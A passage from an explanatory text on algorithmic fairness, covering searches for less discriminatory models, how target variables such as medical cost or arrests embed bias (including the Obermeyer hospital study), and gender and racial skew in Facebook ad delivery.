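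These gains are an upper limit. The calculation includes lists of decisions that ordinary training methods might never produce, and it relies on estimated probabilities. It also uses group membership explicitly. Approving women just below the cutoff and rejecting men just above it amounts to setting separate cutoffs for men and women, which Lipton and colleagues studied. Where the law forbids separate cutoffs, developers have to search for these gains less directly.

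### What a search can achieve

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) examines whether accuracy makes some disparity unavoidable. A perfectly accurate model selects exactly the people who are qualified, so the gap between groups' selection rates equals the gap between their base rates. But reducing this disparity conflicts with accuracy only when accuracy is high.

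The earlier table of 200 job applicants illustrates their result. Each group had 100 applicants, with 60 qualified people in group A and 20 in group B. An employer who started from perfect decisions would have to make at least 40 errors to equalise the selection rates, for example by selecting 40 unqualified people from group B. A model with equal selection rates can therefore be at most 80 per cent accurate. The model in the table was 76 per cent accurate, so an equally accurate set of decisions with no gap in selection rates must exist.

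A fairer and equally useful model is hard to find, since this calculation uses outcomes that an employer learns only later. Laufer and colleagues prove that even with complete information about the population, deciding whether such a model exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. But they also show that a developer with this information could efficiently approximate the fairest model as closely as desired. Dai and colleagues' faster method works because it can reverse decisions one person at a time and use group membership.

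In practice, developers have data on only a sample of people, so they may find a model that looks fair by chance. Laufer and colleagues give an extreme example. A rule could select exactly the people with a positive label in an old dataset and every person in a new one. It would be perfectly accurate on the old data and show no disparity on the new data, but it would be useless to an employer. Developers therefore need to compare models on data they didn't use to build or choose those models.

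To test a simple search, the researchers trained up to 100 models on random samples of the training data, chose the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on a second set of people, and measured its performance on a third set. Utility here means the true positive rate minus a weighted false positive rate.

| Data and model | Change in selection gap (percentage points) | Change in utility | How often the chosen model was the fairest on new data |
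|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, decision tree | −4.5 | −0.011 (not significant) | 73% |
| Census income, logistic regression | −1.7 | −0.019 | 64% |
| Census income, random forest | −1.0 | +0.012 | 37% |
| German credit, random forest | −0.6 (not significant) | +0.003 (not significant) | 1% |

The search worked on the census data, and for random forests it also improved utility. On the German data, it was no better at finding the fairest model than picking one of the 100 at random. Dai and colleagues had found that the gap in the German data could be eliminated with almost no loss of performance, so the existence of fairer decisions is little evidence that retraining will find them. The German dataset has only 1,000 people, and the original models' gap was already small.

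A developer who searches in good faith will also sometimes reject a model that later proves fairer. Even a carefully chosen model may not be as fair in a different population, as happened when chest X-ray models were moved between hospitals.

A developer could keep retraining forever in search of a fairer model. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for when to stop. The developer decides in advance how large the expected gain in fairness must be to justify the cost of training another model. After each run, the method calculates an upper bound on the expected gain, and the search ends when the bound falls below that level. On credit and housing data, the actual gain fell to hundredths of a percentage point per model after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than ten.

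This rule can show that repeating the same procedure is no longer worthwhile, but a different procedure might still find a better model. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing different types of model as well as variants of one type. It also reports that an earlier method from the National Fair Housing Alliance, which adjusts how the model is trained, reduced racial disparities in mortgage approvals by 13 per cent without loss of accuracy. All these searches keep the target variable fixed, although a developer could change that too.

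### More qualified people than places

Multiplicity takes a different form when an organisation has a fixed number of places. An organisation with 10 places and 25 qualified applicants can fill every place with a qualified person in more than 3.2 million ways. Jain, Wang and colleagues call this allocation multiplicity, and in *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) they tested how many of the possible selections equally good models produce.

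The researchers simulated a hospital choosing among 1,000 patients for a care programme, using records based on those of a real hospital. Patients qualified if they would have at least a certain number of chronic illnesses in the following year. They produced equally good models by changing the features, the sample of training data, the order of the data, or the internal numbers of a trained network. Each model gave the places to the patients it ranked highest.

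The measure of racial disparity is the average number of chronic illnesses among selected Black patients divided by the average among selected white patients. A ratio above 1 means that the selected Black patients were sicker on average, which suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to be selected. The lowest ratio from any of the four methods was about 1.2, while an equally useful allocation could achieve about 0.9. That allocation uses knowledge of who will become ill, so the difference reflects missing information as well as the limits of searching among models.

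The models' decisions were also too similar to give rejected patients much of a second chance. Two allocations from equally good models treated a patient the same way about 95 per cent of the time, compared with about 75 per cent for two random allocations of equal usefulness. Depending on the method, between 10 and 30 per cent of qualified patients received no place from any of the models. Giving each of the ten lenders in the earlier example a different but equally accurate model would therefore not make their errors independent.

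Jain and colleagues also tested a lottery, which is the kind of randomness that Creel and Hellman recommend. It gave three quarters of the places to the highest-ranked patients and drew the rest at random from the next-ranked patients, with two patients for every remaining place. The lottery changed the share of places that went to qualified patients by no more than about two percentage points. But qualified patients whom the model ranked below the lottery group still had no chance of a place.

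## How a vague goal becomes a target variable

A developer can retrain a model a hundred times in search of a fairer version, but each version predicts the same target variable, which someone had to choose. A hospital that wants to "help the patients who need it" has no column for need in its records, so its developers have to use something the hospital does record, such as medical bills. If bills understate one group's need, a model can predict them perfectly and still direct too little help to that group.

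### From a goal to a column of data

An employer who wants "good" salespeople may be hoping for personable ones, but it is hard to say what counts as personable and harder still to measure it. Sales figures are already on file. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, use this example to explain how a goal turns into a target variable. They describe three ways in which the choice can produce a disparity:

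- The chosen quality may be more common in one group than in another. The employer may have a sound business reason for wanting it, which matters in law, or may have overlooked a target that would serve the business equally well with a smaller disparity.
- The records may be less accurate for some groups. If managers give men the richest sales territories, for instance, sales figures will understate women's ability.
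- The available features may predict the target less well for some groups, who then suffer more errors.

A disparity can also enter earlier, when an organisation decides whom it wants to benefit. Some US colleges calculate how to attract the best students for the least financial aid. A college can use $20,000 to cover one poor student's full tuition, or split it into four discounts for wealthier students who will pay the rest of their fees. The second option brings in an extra $240,000 over four years. A model that predicts how large a discount would persuade each applicant to enrol could be equally accurate for rich and poor, but the college would still use it to move aid towards the rich.

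To see how teams make these choices in practice, one of the two researchers worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large US company. One of its subsidiaries, which they call CarCorp, collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and sold these "leads" to car dealers. A manager asked the data scientists to help improve the quality of the leads, and the meaning of "quality" then changed several times:

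1. The business team agreed that a good lead was someone to whom a dealer could sell a car on credit.
2. Dealers had different rules for approving loans, so a good lead became someone whom a particular dealer would finance. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved.
3. CarCorp did have approximate credit scores for about a tenth of its leads, so the team considered predicting scores for the rest.
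4. Market research suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved the chance of approval. A good lead became someone with a score above 500.

The last version failed because many of the recorded scores were ranges that straddled the cutoff, such as 476–525, and the models did little better than chance in that range. The company halted the project.

The two final versions would have affected borrowers differently. If CarCorp had matched people to dealers, someone with a score of 480 could still have reached a dealer who had lent to similar people before. With the cutoff at 500, that person's details might never have reached a dealer. But matching would have reproduced any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions, whereas the cutoff might have led them to consider customers they had previously turned away. Passi and Barocas do not think either version is clearly fairer. They report that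 the team never explicitly debated the ethics of the choice, which depended mainly on what data the company had and how much more data would cost. The project never reached customers, so the case is an example of how a target can drift, but not evidence that the drift harmed anyone.

### Constructs and the records that stand in for them

Nobody can directly observe a construct such as health need, teaching ability or the risk of reoffending. People infer it from things they can record, and each inference rests on assumptions. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argues that many harms blamed on unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between the construct and the data recorded to measure it. Developers struggle to anticipate these mismatches because they tend to treat the two as the same thing.

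Random mistakes in a record tend to cancel out across many people, but mistakes that differ between groups do not. On dating websites, for example, men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by a larger amount, so the reported figures exaggerate the difference in height between the sexes.

Social scientists have long had ways to check a measure before relying on it. One is to repeat the measurement when nothing important has changed. A New York teacher, Tim Clifford, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model that judged teachers by their pupils' test results. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. According to Human Rights Watch, the system for Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, added up the wages a claimant received in a one-month window that started when they applied. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on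 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and would receive less benefit as a result. Repeating the calculation with the start of the window moved by a few days would have exposed this flaw.

Other checks concern construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the construct:

- The measure should cover the whole construct and little else. Income is a poor measure of social position for a wealthy artist who earns almost nothing.
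- It should agree with other measures that people have good reason to trust. Another teacher, Sarah Wysocki, received a low score from a test-based model despite excellent reviews from her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents.
- It should not track some other construct more closely than theory would lead anyone to expect.
- It should be related to outcomes that the construct affects, including ones that played no part in building the measure.

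Jacobs and Wallach add that people should consider the consequences of using a measure, and that validity is always a matter of degree. Machine-learning developers usually test instead how well the model predicts the label for new cases, and that test cannot expose a flaw in the label itself.

### A perfect prediction of the wrong quantity

Suppose a patient's medical spending equals their need multiplied by their access to care. Access is 1 for group A and 0.75 for group B, perhaps because members of B live further from a clinic or find it harder to take time off work. Each group has 100 members, with 20 at each level of need from 1 to 5. A hospital offers extra help to everyone whose predicted spending is at least 3.

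| Need | Spending in group A | Spending in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.75 |

A model that predicts spending perfectly admits members of A with need 3 or higher, but members of B only with need 4 or higher. It admits 60 people from A and 40 from B. Its predictions of spending are free of errors and perfectly calibrated in both groups, but it misses 20 of the 60 members of B with need 3 or higher, who are as ill as the people it admits from A.

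The selection rates can look fair even when members of group B have to be sicker than members of group A to get help. If group B were sicker, so that 60 of its members had a need of at least 4, the hospital would admit 60 people from each group, and the impact ratio would be 1.

The label produces this disparity only if the model also has a feature that carries information about access. If its only feature were an accurate measure of need, the model would predict the same spending for everyone who was equally ill. Last year's spending is an obvious example of a feature that would reproduce the gap, because it already reflects the same barriers. This fits the experiments by Ceccon and colleagues, in which false labels for one group widened the gap only when other features identified the group's members well.

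### An algorithm that predicted cost

The best-documented real case closely resembles this example. Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to decide which patients to consider. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one widely used algorithm's scores, its input data and the patients' later health records.

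The sample came from a large academic hospital and covered 2013 to 2015. It included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, all insured. The algorithm used insurance claims data from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were at or above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether the patients would benefit from the programme.

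The researchers compared Black and white patients with the same score.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic illnesses at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score was well calibrated by race as a prediction of cost. But at the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had 26.3 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia. The researchers estimate that the difference in diabetes severity alone corresponds to a 30 per cent difference in the death rate.

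Black patients' medical costs were $1,801 a year lower, on average, than those of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues give several possible reasons. Poverty can make care hard to reach even for people with insurance, Black patients have reason to distrust the health system, and some doctors perceive them differently. In one randomised trial they cite, Black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was Black.

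Black patients were much sicker than white patients, with an average of 1.9 chronic illnesses compared with 1.2, and the algorithm reflected only part of that difference. The usual comparisons between groups would have missed this problem. Black patients cost more on average, at $8,442 a year compared with $7,540. They also made up about 12 per cent of the sample but 17.7 per cent of those above the threshold, so they were about 1.6 times as likely as white patients to qualify. Someone who checked only this impact ratio might have concluded that the algorithm favoured them.

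To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers simulated a programme without the gap. They compared the lowest-scoring white patient above the threshold with the highest-scoring Black patient below it, and swapped them if the Black patient was sicker. They repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those above the threshold before the simulation and 46.5 per cent after it.

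That second figure is not a forecast of what a better algorithm would do, because the simulation uses patients' actual health, which nobody knows when the hospital selects patients. The simulation also only replaces white patients with Black ones, so it never adds a very ill white patient whom the score missed.

### Changing only the label

Another experiment in the same study is a better guide to what a developer could achieve. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in their label, using two thirds of the data and again leaving out race. One predicted total costs, another avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third the number of active chronic illnesses. They then looked at the highest-scoring 3 per cent of patients in the remaining third of the data.

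| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but all three did reasonably well on the others. A developer who looked only at predictive performance could have justified choosing any of them. But the share of selected patients who were Black was almost twice as high for one model as for another.

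The original score shaped which patients doctors considered, and the doctors' review did little to correct its effect. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, keeping each band's enrolment rate the same, the figure would have been 18.3 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.83). If doctors had instead chosen the patients with the worst predicted health within each band, it would have been 26.9 per cent.

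The researchers then contacted the developer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data of about 3.7 million insured patients and found the same pattern. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The two teams kept the features and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They planned to build the improvement into a future version of the product.

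The reduction was measured in a test on past data, which doesn't show how many hospitals later adopted a corrected version. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) still described tools that predict cost in place of health as widely deployed, but it cited the 2019 study as evidence. Researchers have also developed ways to catch the problem earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) reports that a method called AEquity could identify the less biased label from a race-balanced sample of 1,024 patients, about 3 per cent of the available data. A hospital could run such a check before building a full model, provided it had recorded the less biased label as well as the more biased one.

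### Cost, need and benefit

The programme's goal could be read in at least three ways. If the hospital wanted to save money, which was part of the purpose, future cost was a reasonable target. If it wanted to help the sickest patients, a measure of health was better. If it wanted to do the most good with limited places, it should have chosen the patients whose health the programme would improve most.

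The third reading, benefit from the programme, is the closest to what a care programme is for, and neither cost nor illness measures it. The patients with the greatest needs may not benefit most, although health systems assume they will. Suppose a programme would lower one patient's chance of an emergency admission from 60 to 55 per cent and another's from 40 to 20 per cent. The first patient is at greater risk, but the programme lowers the second patient's risk by four times as many percentage points. Liu and colleagues describe this distinction using two outcomes for each person, Y(0) without the intervention and Y(1) with it. Ranking by need uses a prediction of Y(0), while ranking by benefit uses a prediction of the difference between Y(1) and Y(0).

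Predicting benefit is much harder because nobody observes the same person's outcomes both with and without the programme. A hospital would need to compare similar patients inside and outside the programme, ideally after assigning some places at random. The hospital might also have good reasons to prefer need. Many people think the worst off should come first even when someone else would gain more, and Liu and colleagues accept this as a legitimate aim as long as the institution states it openly.

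The 26.3 per cent gap is therefore a disparity relative to need. The study did not measure the effect on benefit. Black patients also lost the most benefit if benefit rises with illness, but the effect could be smaller or larger if the programme helps moderately ill patients most.

Need itself is not easy to record either. A count of chronic illnesses includes only diagnosed ones, and Black patients in the sample had fewer outpatient visits than white patients despite being sicker. If some of their illnesses went undiagnosed, the count understates both their need and the gap between the two groups. The laboratory results are useful partly because they don't depend on a diagnosis, although patients still have to visit a clinic to be tested.

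### Arrests recorded in place of crimes

The developer of the COMPAS risk tool defined reoffending as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". As Jacobs and Wallach note, this counts false arrests and leaves out crimes that never lead to an arrest. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, people who behave the same way in each will have different records. A score calibrated for arrests may then be badly calibrated for crimes.

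Comparing COMPAS with other risk tools would not reveal the problem, because tools that also use arrests as their label will tend to produce similar scores. Hospitals could at least compare bills with blood tests, but courts have no equivalent record of the crimes people actually commit.

Adding features can make a model worse if the label it is trained on is wrong in a systematic way. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) challenges the common view that developers should include every available feature because training will filter out the useless ones. That reasoning holds if the label is correct or contains only random noise.

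To see why, imagine two neighbourhoods. In each, half the residents have a 60 per cent chance of committing an offence in any year, and the other half have a 20 per cent chance. Police make an arrest for 80 per cent of offences in the first neighbourhood and 40 per cent in the second. Now consider the residents with no arrest last year.

| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Will offend this year | 35% | 38% |
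| Police will arrest this year | 28% | 15% |

A clean record is better evidence of good behaviour where police catch most offenders, so people with clean records in the heavily policed area are slightly less likely to offend, but nearly twice as likely to be arrested. A model will predict arrests more accurately if it includes the neighbourhood, but it will then rank these residents as the greater risk. Without the neighbourhood, it would rank the two groups equally, which is closer to the truth.

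Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general rule for cases like this. Under certain conditions, leaving out a feature improves predictions of the true outcome if, after accounting for the other features, it is related to the label in one direction and to the true outcome in the other. Deleting a feature can thus make a model both more accurate and less unequal. But applying the rule requires knowing how the feature relates to the true outcome, and that information is usually missing. When the researchers applied it to 25,918 felony cases from a US county, they had the arrest records but had to simulate the data on crimes.

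### Mistakes recorded in place of fraud

Fraud is hard to record because it depends on what a person intended. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026), which proposes a statistical test for models that predict something they should not, describes a model that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions built to detect fraudulent welfare claims. The department labeled claims by whether they contained an inaccuracy, so the label covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate fraud. Investigations later found that the model made more errors for some groups than for others, including by age and disability.

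An example shows how the label could produce such a result. Suppose two groups each make 1,000 claims, and 20 of each group's claims are fraudulent. Members of the first group make honest mistakes in another 30 claims. Members of the second find the forms harder to complete, or have circumstances harder to describe, and make honest mistakes in another 80. A perfect predictor of inaccuracy would flag 50 claims from the first group and 100 from the second, although both groups commit fraud equally often. Investigators would examine honest people over 30 claims in the first group and 80 in the second.

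This mechanism is plausible, but Coston's brief account does not establish that it caused the disparities in the British system. Whether a label is biased also depends partly on what an organisation does with the prediction. This label would be less objectionable if the department's goal were to correct wrong payments. Mistakes cost public money too, so the department could reasonably look for all inaccuracies, and it would have good reason to send the people it flagged a letter offering help with the form instead of opening a fraud investigation.

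### Several defensible targets

Bills and arrests are poor records of need and crime, but in other cases several targets are reasonable and none is clearly correct. Even with loan default, a lender has to decide how many missed payments count.

Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues (2024), in *FairTargetSim*, built a simulator that lets people see the effect of such choices. The user plays an employer and decides how much weight to give five traits in a "good" employee: memory, processing speed, reasoning, attention and behavioural restraint. The simulator applies those weights to real people's cognitive test results, labels some of the high scorers as good employees, and trains a model to find similar applicants. The user then does the same with different weights and compares the two models. The share of men and women among the selected applicants often changes considerably. (Commercial systems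 of this kind usually ask the employer to name current employees who are good at the job, which leaves the weights implicit.)

Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, provide a way to measure how much the choice matters. They start from several defensible targets and train a model to predict each one. They then put the predictions on a common scale and combine them with weights that add up to 1:

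score = w₁ × prediction 1 + w₂ × prediction 2 + w₃ × prediction 3

Choosing a single target means setting one weight to 1 and the others to 0. An organisation with a fixed number of places selects the people with the highest scores. If someone gets a place under some weights but not others, their result depends on a value judgement about the goal.

The study applied this method to the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, which were partly synthetic to protect patients' privacy. The three targets were again total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic illnesses. For nearly 5 per cent of patients, selection depended on the weights on these targets. When the study fixed the target and varied only the choice among models that predicted it almost equally well, the figure was about 1 to 2 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two percentages have different denominators,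 and the study used linear models and only part of the data. Still, the choice of target appears to matter more here than the random seeds and training samples that cause ordinary model multiplicity.

When the researchers selected the top 3 per cent of patients, changing the target altered the selected patients' share of costs or illnesses by less than 5 percentage points, but it altered the proportion who were Black by more than 10 points. That proportion was highest with weights of 0.95 for chronic illnesses and 0.05 for total costs, and this combination still performed reasonably well on all three outcomes. A hospital that is unsure which target is right can therefore reduce the disparity without giving up much on any outcome.

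When the programme was large enough to take 10 per cent of patients, more than half of the places went to people who would have received one under every combination of weights. A hospital can defend those selections without settling what "need" means, but it has to give a reason for the others.

### Were these disparities foreseeable?

One could object that these disparities came from inattention and had little to do with machine learning. A clerk who ranked patients by hand, using last year's bills, would also have favoured white patients. Researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The remedy required only a different label, not a new algorithm. Jacobs and Wallach agree that people could have anticipated some of these harms by checking their measurements first.

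The objection is largely right about the direction of the disparity in the hospital case. Anyone who knew the research on access to care and asked what a medical bill measures could have predicted which patients would be disadvantaged. Label bias is also easier to prevent than a disparity that comes from an invisible pattern in an X-ray, because people can examine a proposed label before training a model. The size of the disparity was much harder to predict because it depended on the other features, the threshold and how ill the patients just below the threshold were. The researchers needed detailed health records to measure it.

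Predicting cost was an industry-wide practice, so inattention is too simple an explanation for it. The Society of Actuaries evaluated the accuracy of ten widely used health algorithms by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, universities and government agencies built similar tools. Liu and colleagues argue that predicting cost follows naturally from how hospitals produce data. Hospitals collect much of their data to bill insurers, so cost is the quantity they record most completely.

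Interviews with practitioners support this explanation. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) asked 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, how they choose target variables. The data scientists usually had to start with whatever data already existed and try out options until something seemed good enough, whereas most textbooks on measurement assume that people define a construct first and then collect suitable data. They cared about validity, but they weighed it against four other criteria: whether the target was simple, whether a model could predict it, whether it would work in other places, and how much time and money it would take. They often acknowledged that the result was imperfect, and sometimes abandoned a project when no target was good enough.

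People who make this trade-off are not simply careless, but it favours targets that a model can predict well, and machine learning contributes to the problem in this way. Supervised learning requires a recorded value for every past case, so a quantity that a computer system logs automatically is easier to use than one that someone would have to assess by hand. Standard tests then score the model on how well it matches that value. The clerk with the pencil might notice that a very sick patient had suspiciously low bills, but the commercial algorithm scored millions of people and predicted their costs well enough that its users saw no sign of a problem.

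Software for checking fairness has also largely overlooked the choice of target. Guerdan and colleagues knew of only two tools designed to help people make that choice, one of them by Gala and colleagues. Most others compare groups using the label that the developers have already chosen.

The objection is weakest for goals with several reasonable readings. CarCorp's team could have foreseen that a credit-score cutoff would exclude some borrowers and that matching might repeat dealers' prejudices. But to judge which was worse, they would have needed to decide whether they cared more about people's chances of getting a loan or about correcting the dealers' past decisions, and they could not have settled that from the goal "improve the quality of our leads."

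## Advertising systems that optimise clicks and cost

An advertiser's goal can be far more precise than "improve the quality of our leads". "The most clicks for the money" is one a computer can pursue directly, because it can count clicks and costs exactly. But that objective doesn't specify who should see the advertisement. This matters for job and housing ads, because people can't apply for a job or home they never hear about.

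### How an auction selects an audience

Whenever Facebook has a free advertising slot on someone's screen, it holds an automatic auction among the advertisers whose target audience includes that person.

1. The advertiser has already set a target audience, a budget and an objective, such as views, clicks or sales. Facebook usually works out the bid for each user on the advertiser's behalf.
2. Models predict how likely this user is to respond to each ad and rate the ad's quality.
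3. The system combines these numbers into a total value for each ad and shows the ad with the highest one.
4. It deducts the cost from the advertiser's budget and tries to spread the rest over the campaign.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Meta, Facebook's owner, uses for the ranking:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

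Suppose an employer bids 10 cents per click for everyone, and a retailer bids 12 cents for women only. The two ads have the same quality score, and every user has a 2 per cent chance of clicking on either. For a woman, the job ad's bid contributes 10 × 0.02 = 0.20 to its total value and the retailer's contributes 12 × 0.02 = 0.24, so the retailer wins. The retailer doesn't compete for men, so the job ad reaches only men, although the employer bid the same for both sexes and the retailer only wanted customers. Even if women were 10 per cent more likely to click on the job ad, it would still lose, with 0.22 against 0.24.

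A bigger budget can change the audience. Suppose 100 clicks are available from men at 10 cents each and 100 from women at 13 cents each. A system that maximises clicks will spend a $10 budget entirely on clicks from men. With $23, it can buy all 200 clicks, half of them from women.

### A careers ad in 191 countries

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, studied a real campaign for a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The same ad ran on Facebook in 191 countries and targeted men and women over 18. The website bid up to $0.20 per click, and raised the limit to as much as $0.60 in 29 countries where the ad was slow to reach 5,000 people. The researchers later ran similar ads in the United States on three other platforms.

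| Platform | Views by men | Views by women | Men's click rate | Women's click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 2,531,798 | 1,983,915 | 0.13% | 0.17% |
| Google's display network | 38,000 | 26,817 | 0.97% | 1.71% |
| Twitter | 66,243 | 52,363 | Not available | Not available |
| Instagram | 9,595 | 1,560 | 0.59% | 0.27% |

On Facebook, men saw the ad about 28 per cent more often than women overall, and 45 per cent more often among people aged 35 to 44. Women who saw the ad were more likely than men to click on it, which suggests that the system had not learned that women were less interested. Women were also at least as active on Facebook as men. The gap in the number of men and women reached did not vary significantly with a country's wealth, or with women's schooling or labour-market participation there, so local prejudice was an unlikely cause.

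Lambrecht and Tucker favour price as the explanation. They collected the bids that Facebook recommended to advertisers for each age group and sex, and found that these were about 5 cents higher for women, compared with an overall average of 45 cents. The difference was largest between the ages of 25 and 44. It may arise because women were more likely than men to put a product in their shopping basket after clicking on an ad, a pattern found in data from a separate retailer.

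The careers website paid almost exactly the same per click from men and women, about 12 cents. This fits the price explanation, because the website had set the same maximum bid for both sexes and would have lost many of the more expensive auctions for women.

The evidence is indirect, since the researchers could not observe the auctions. They considered whether Facebook was seeking equal numbers of clicks from different groups, which would also have meant fewer views for women, but rejected this because clicks varied widely by age. However, men clicked 3,570 times and women 3,507 times, so the age comparison does not fully rule out balancing by sex. Instagram provides weaker evidence for the price explanation, because men there were both cheaper to reach and more likely to click.

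Publishing the algorithm's code would not have revealed the problem. An inspector would have found a program that kept advertisers' costs down, but could not have predicted its effect on women without knowing what other advertisers were paying. Lambrecht and Tucker tried the obvious remedy of running separate campaigns for men and women, but Facebook rejected the campaigns because its anti-discrimination policy did not let employers exclude either sex.

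### Images that people could not see

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of price directly by running the same ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men fell from more than 55 per cent of the audience at the lowest budgets to less than 45 per cent at the highest, as the price explanation predicts.

They then held the budget and target audience constant and varied the ad. An ad about bodybuilding reached an audience that was more than 75 per cent male, and one about cosmetics reached an audience more than 90 per cent female. To find out which part of the ad caused the difference, the researchers removed the headline, text and image, leaving only a link. The audience was then 48 per cent male for the bodybuilding ad and 40 per cent male for the cosmetics ad. Restoring the headline and text made little difference, but restoring the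 image changed the figures to 91 and 5 per cent.

When the researchers swapped the two ads' images after six and a half hours, the sex ratios of the audiences reversed within an hour. Men's and women's click rates did not change noticeably, so Facebook did not seem to be reacting to users' responses. To test this, the researchers took five pictures likely to appeal to men and five likely to appeal to women, and made them 98 per cent transparent. The files still contained the image data, but people saw only a white square. Every ad had the same words and link, and the stated objective was reach, meaning as many viewers as possible.

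Among all US users, the audience was about 60 per cent male for the "masculine" pictures and 45 per cent male for the "feminine" ones. Results were almost the same for the visible and invisible versions. Users could not have responded differently to identical white squares, so Ali and colleagues concluded that Facebook was classifying images automatically and using the result to choose an audience. As with race in X-rays, a model had used pixel patterns that people could not see. The experiment doesn't show how the classifier learned its associations, which may have come from users' earlier clicks on similar pictures.

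The same thing happened with ads for real job listings. The researchers advertised 11 occupations, using five images for each, to the same audience at the same time. Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was over 90 per cent male and over 70 per cent white, while the audience for janitor ads was over 65 per cent female and over 75 per cent Black. Audiences for housing ads also varied, from about 51 to over 72 per cent Black.

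Facebook does not report viewers' race, so the team inferred it from location, using North Carolina voter records to build an audience in which Black and white people lived in different areas. All the job ads faced the same competition from other advertisers, so that competition alone cannot explain the differences. But the results describe only these ads, and other lumber companies' ads might reach different people.

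### Qualifications and the platform's own contribution

A platform could reply that it shows lumber jobs to men because more men are qualified for them. US law lets employers prefer people who have qualifications that a job genuinely requires, so this reply could matter in court. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) introduced a way to test this explanation.

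The study used ads for pairs of jobs that require similar qualifications but have workforces with different sex ratios. For example, driving for the pizza chain Domino's and for the grocery service Instacart requires similar skills, but Domino's drivers are more often men and Instacart's more often women. If a platform selected viewers only by qualifications, both ads should reach a similar mix of men and women. Running the ads at the same time, to the same target audience, also controls for who is online and what other advertisers are bidding.

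Imana and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between paired ads on Facebook but not on LinkedIn. Facebook's delivery apparently reproduced the existing make-up of each company's workforce, a pattern that applicants' ability to drive does not explain. The LinkedIn result does not rule out bias, because the test compares two ads with each other and would miss a bias that sent both mainly to men. The test also controls for qualifications but not for interest, and women may prefer delivering groceries.

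Advertisers can also contribute to the skew. An employer who chooses to optimise for clicks instead of reach may unknowingly lead the system to favour whichever group clicks more.

### Meta's settlement with the US Justice Department

The Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act over skewed delivery of housing ads, as *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) recounts. In the 2022 settlement, Meta agreed to build a Variance Reduction System, which compares the people who see an ad with those who could have seen it. Meta later voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads.

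For each group, the system calculates an eligible ratio and a delivery ratio. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all ad views, from any advertiser, that the target audience received in the past 30 days. The delivery ratio is the group's share of this ad's views. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

variance = ½ Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

If men and women each account for half of the eligible views but men receive 60 per cent of the ad's views, the variance is ½ (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10 per cent. Meta must keep the variance at or below 10 per cent for 91.7 per cent of housing ads with at least 1,000 views when it compares the sexes, and for 81.0 per cent when it compares racial groups. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

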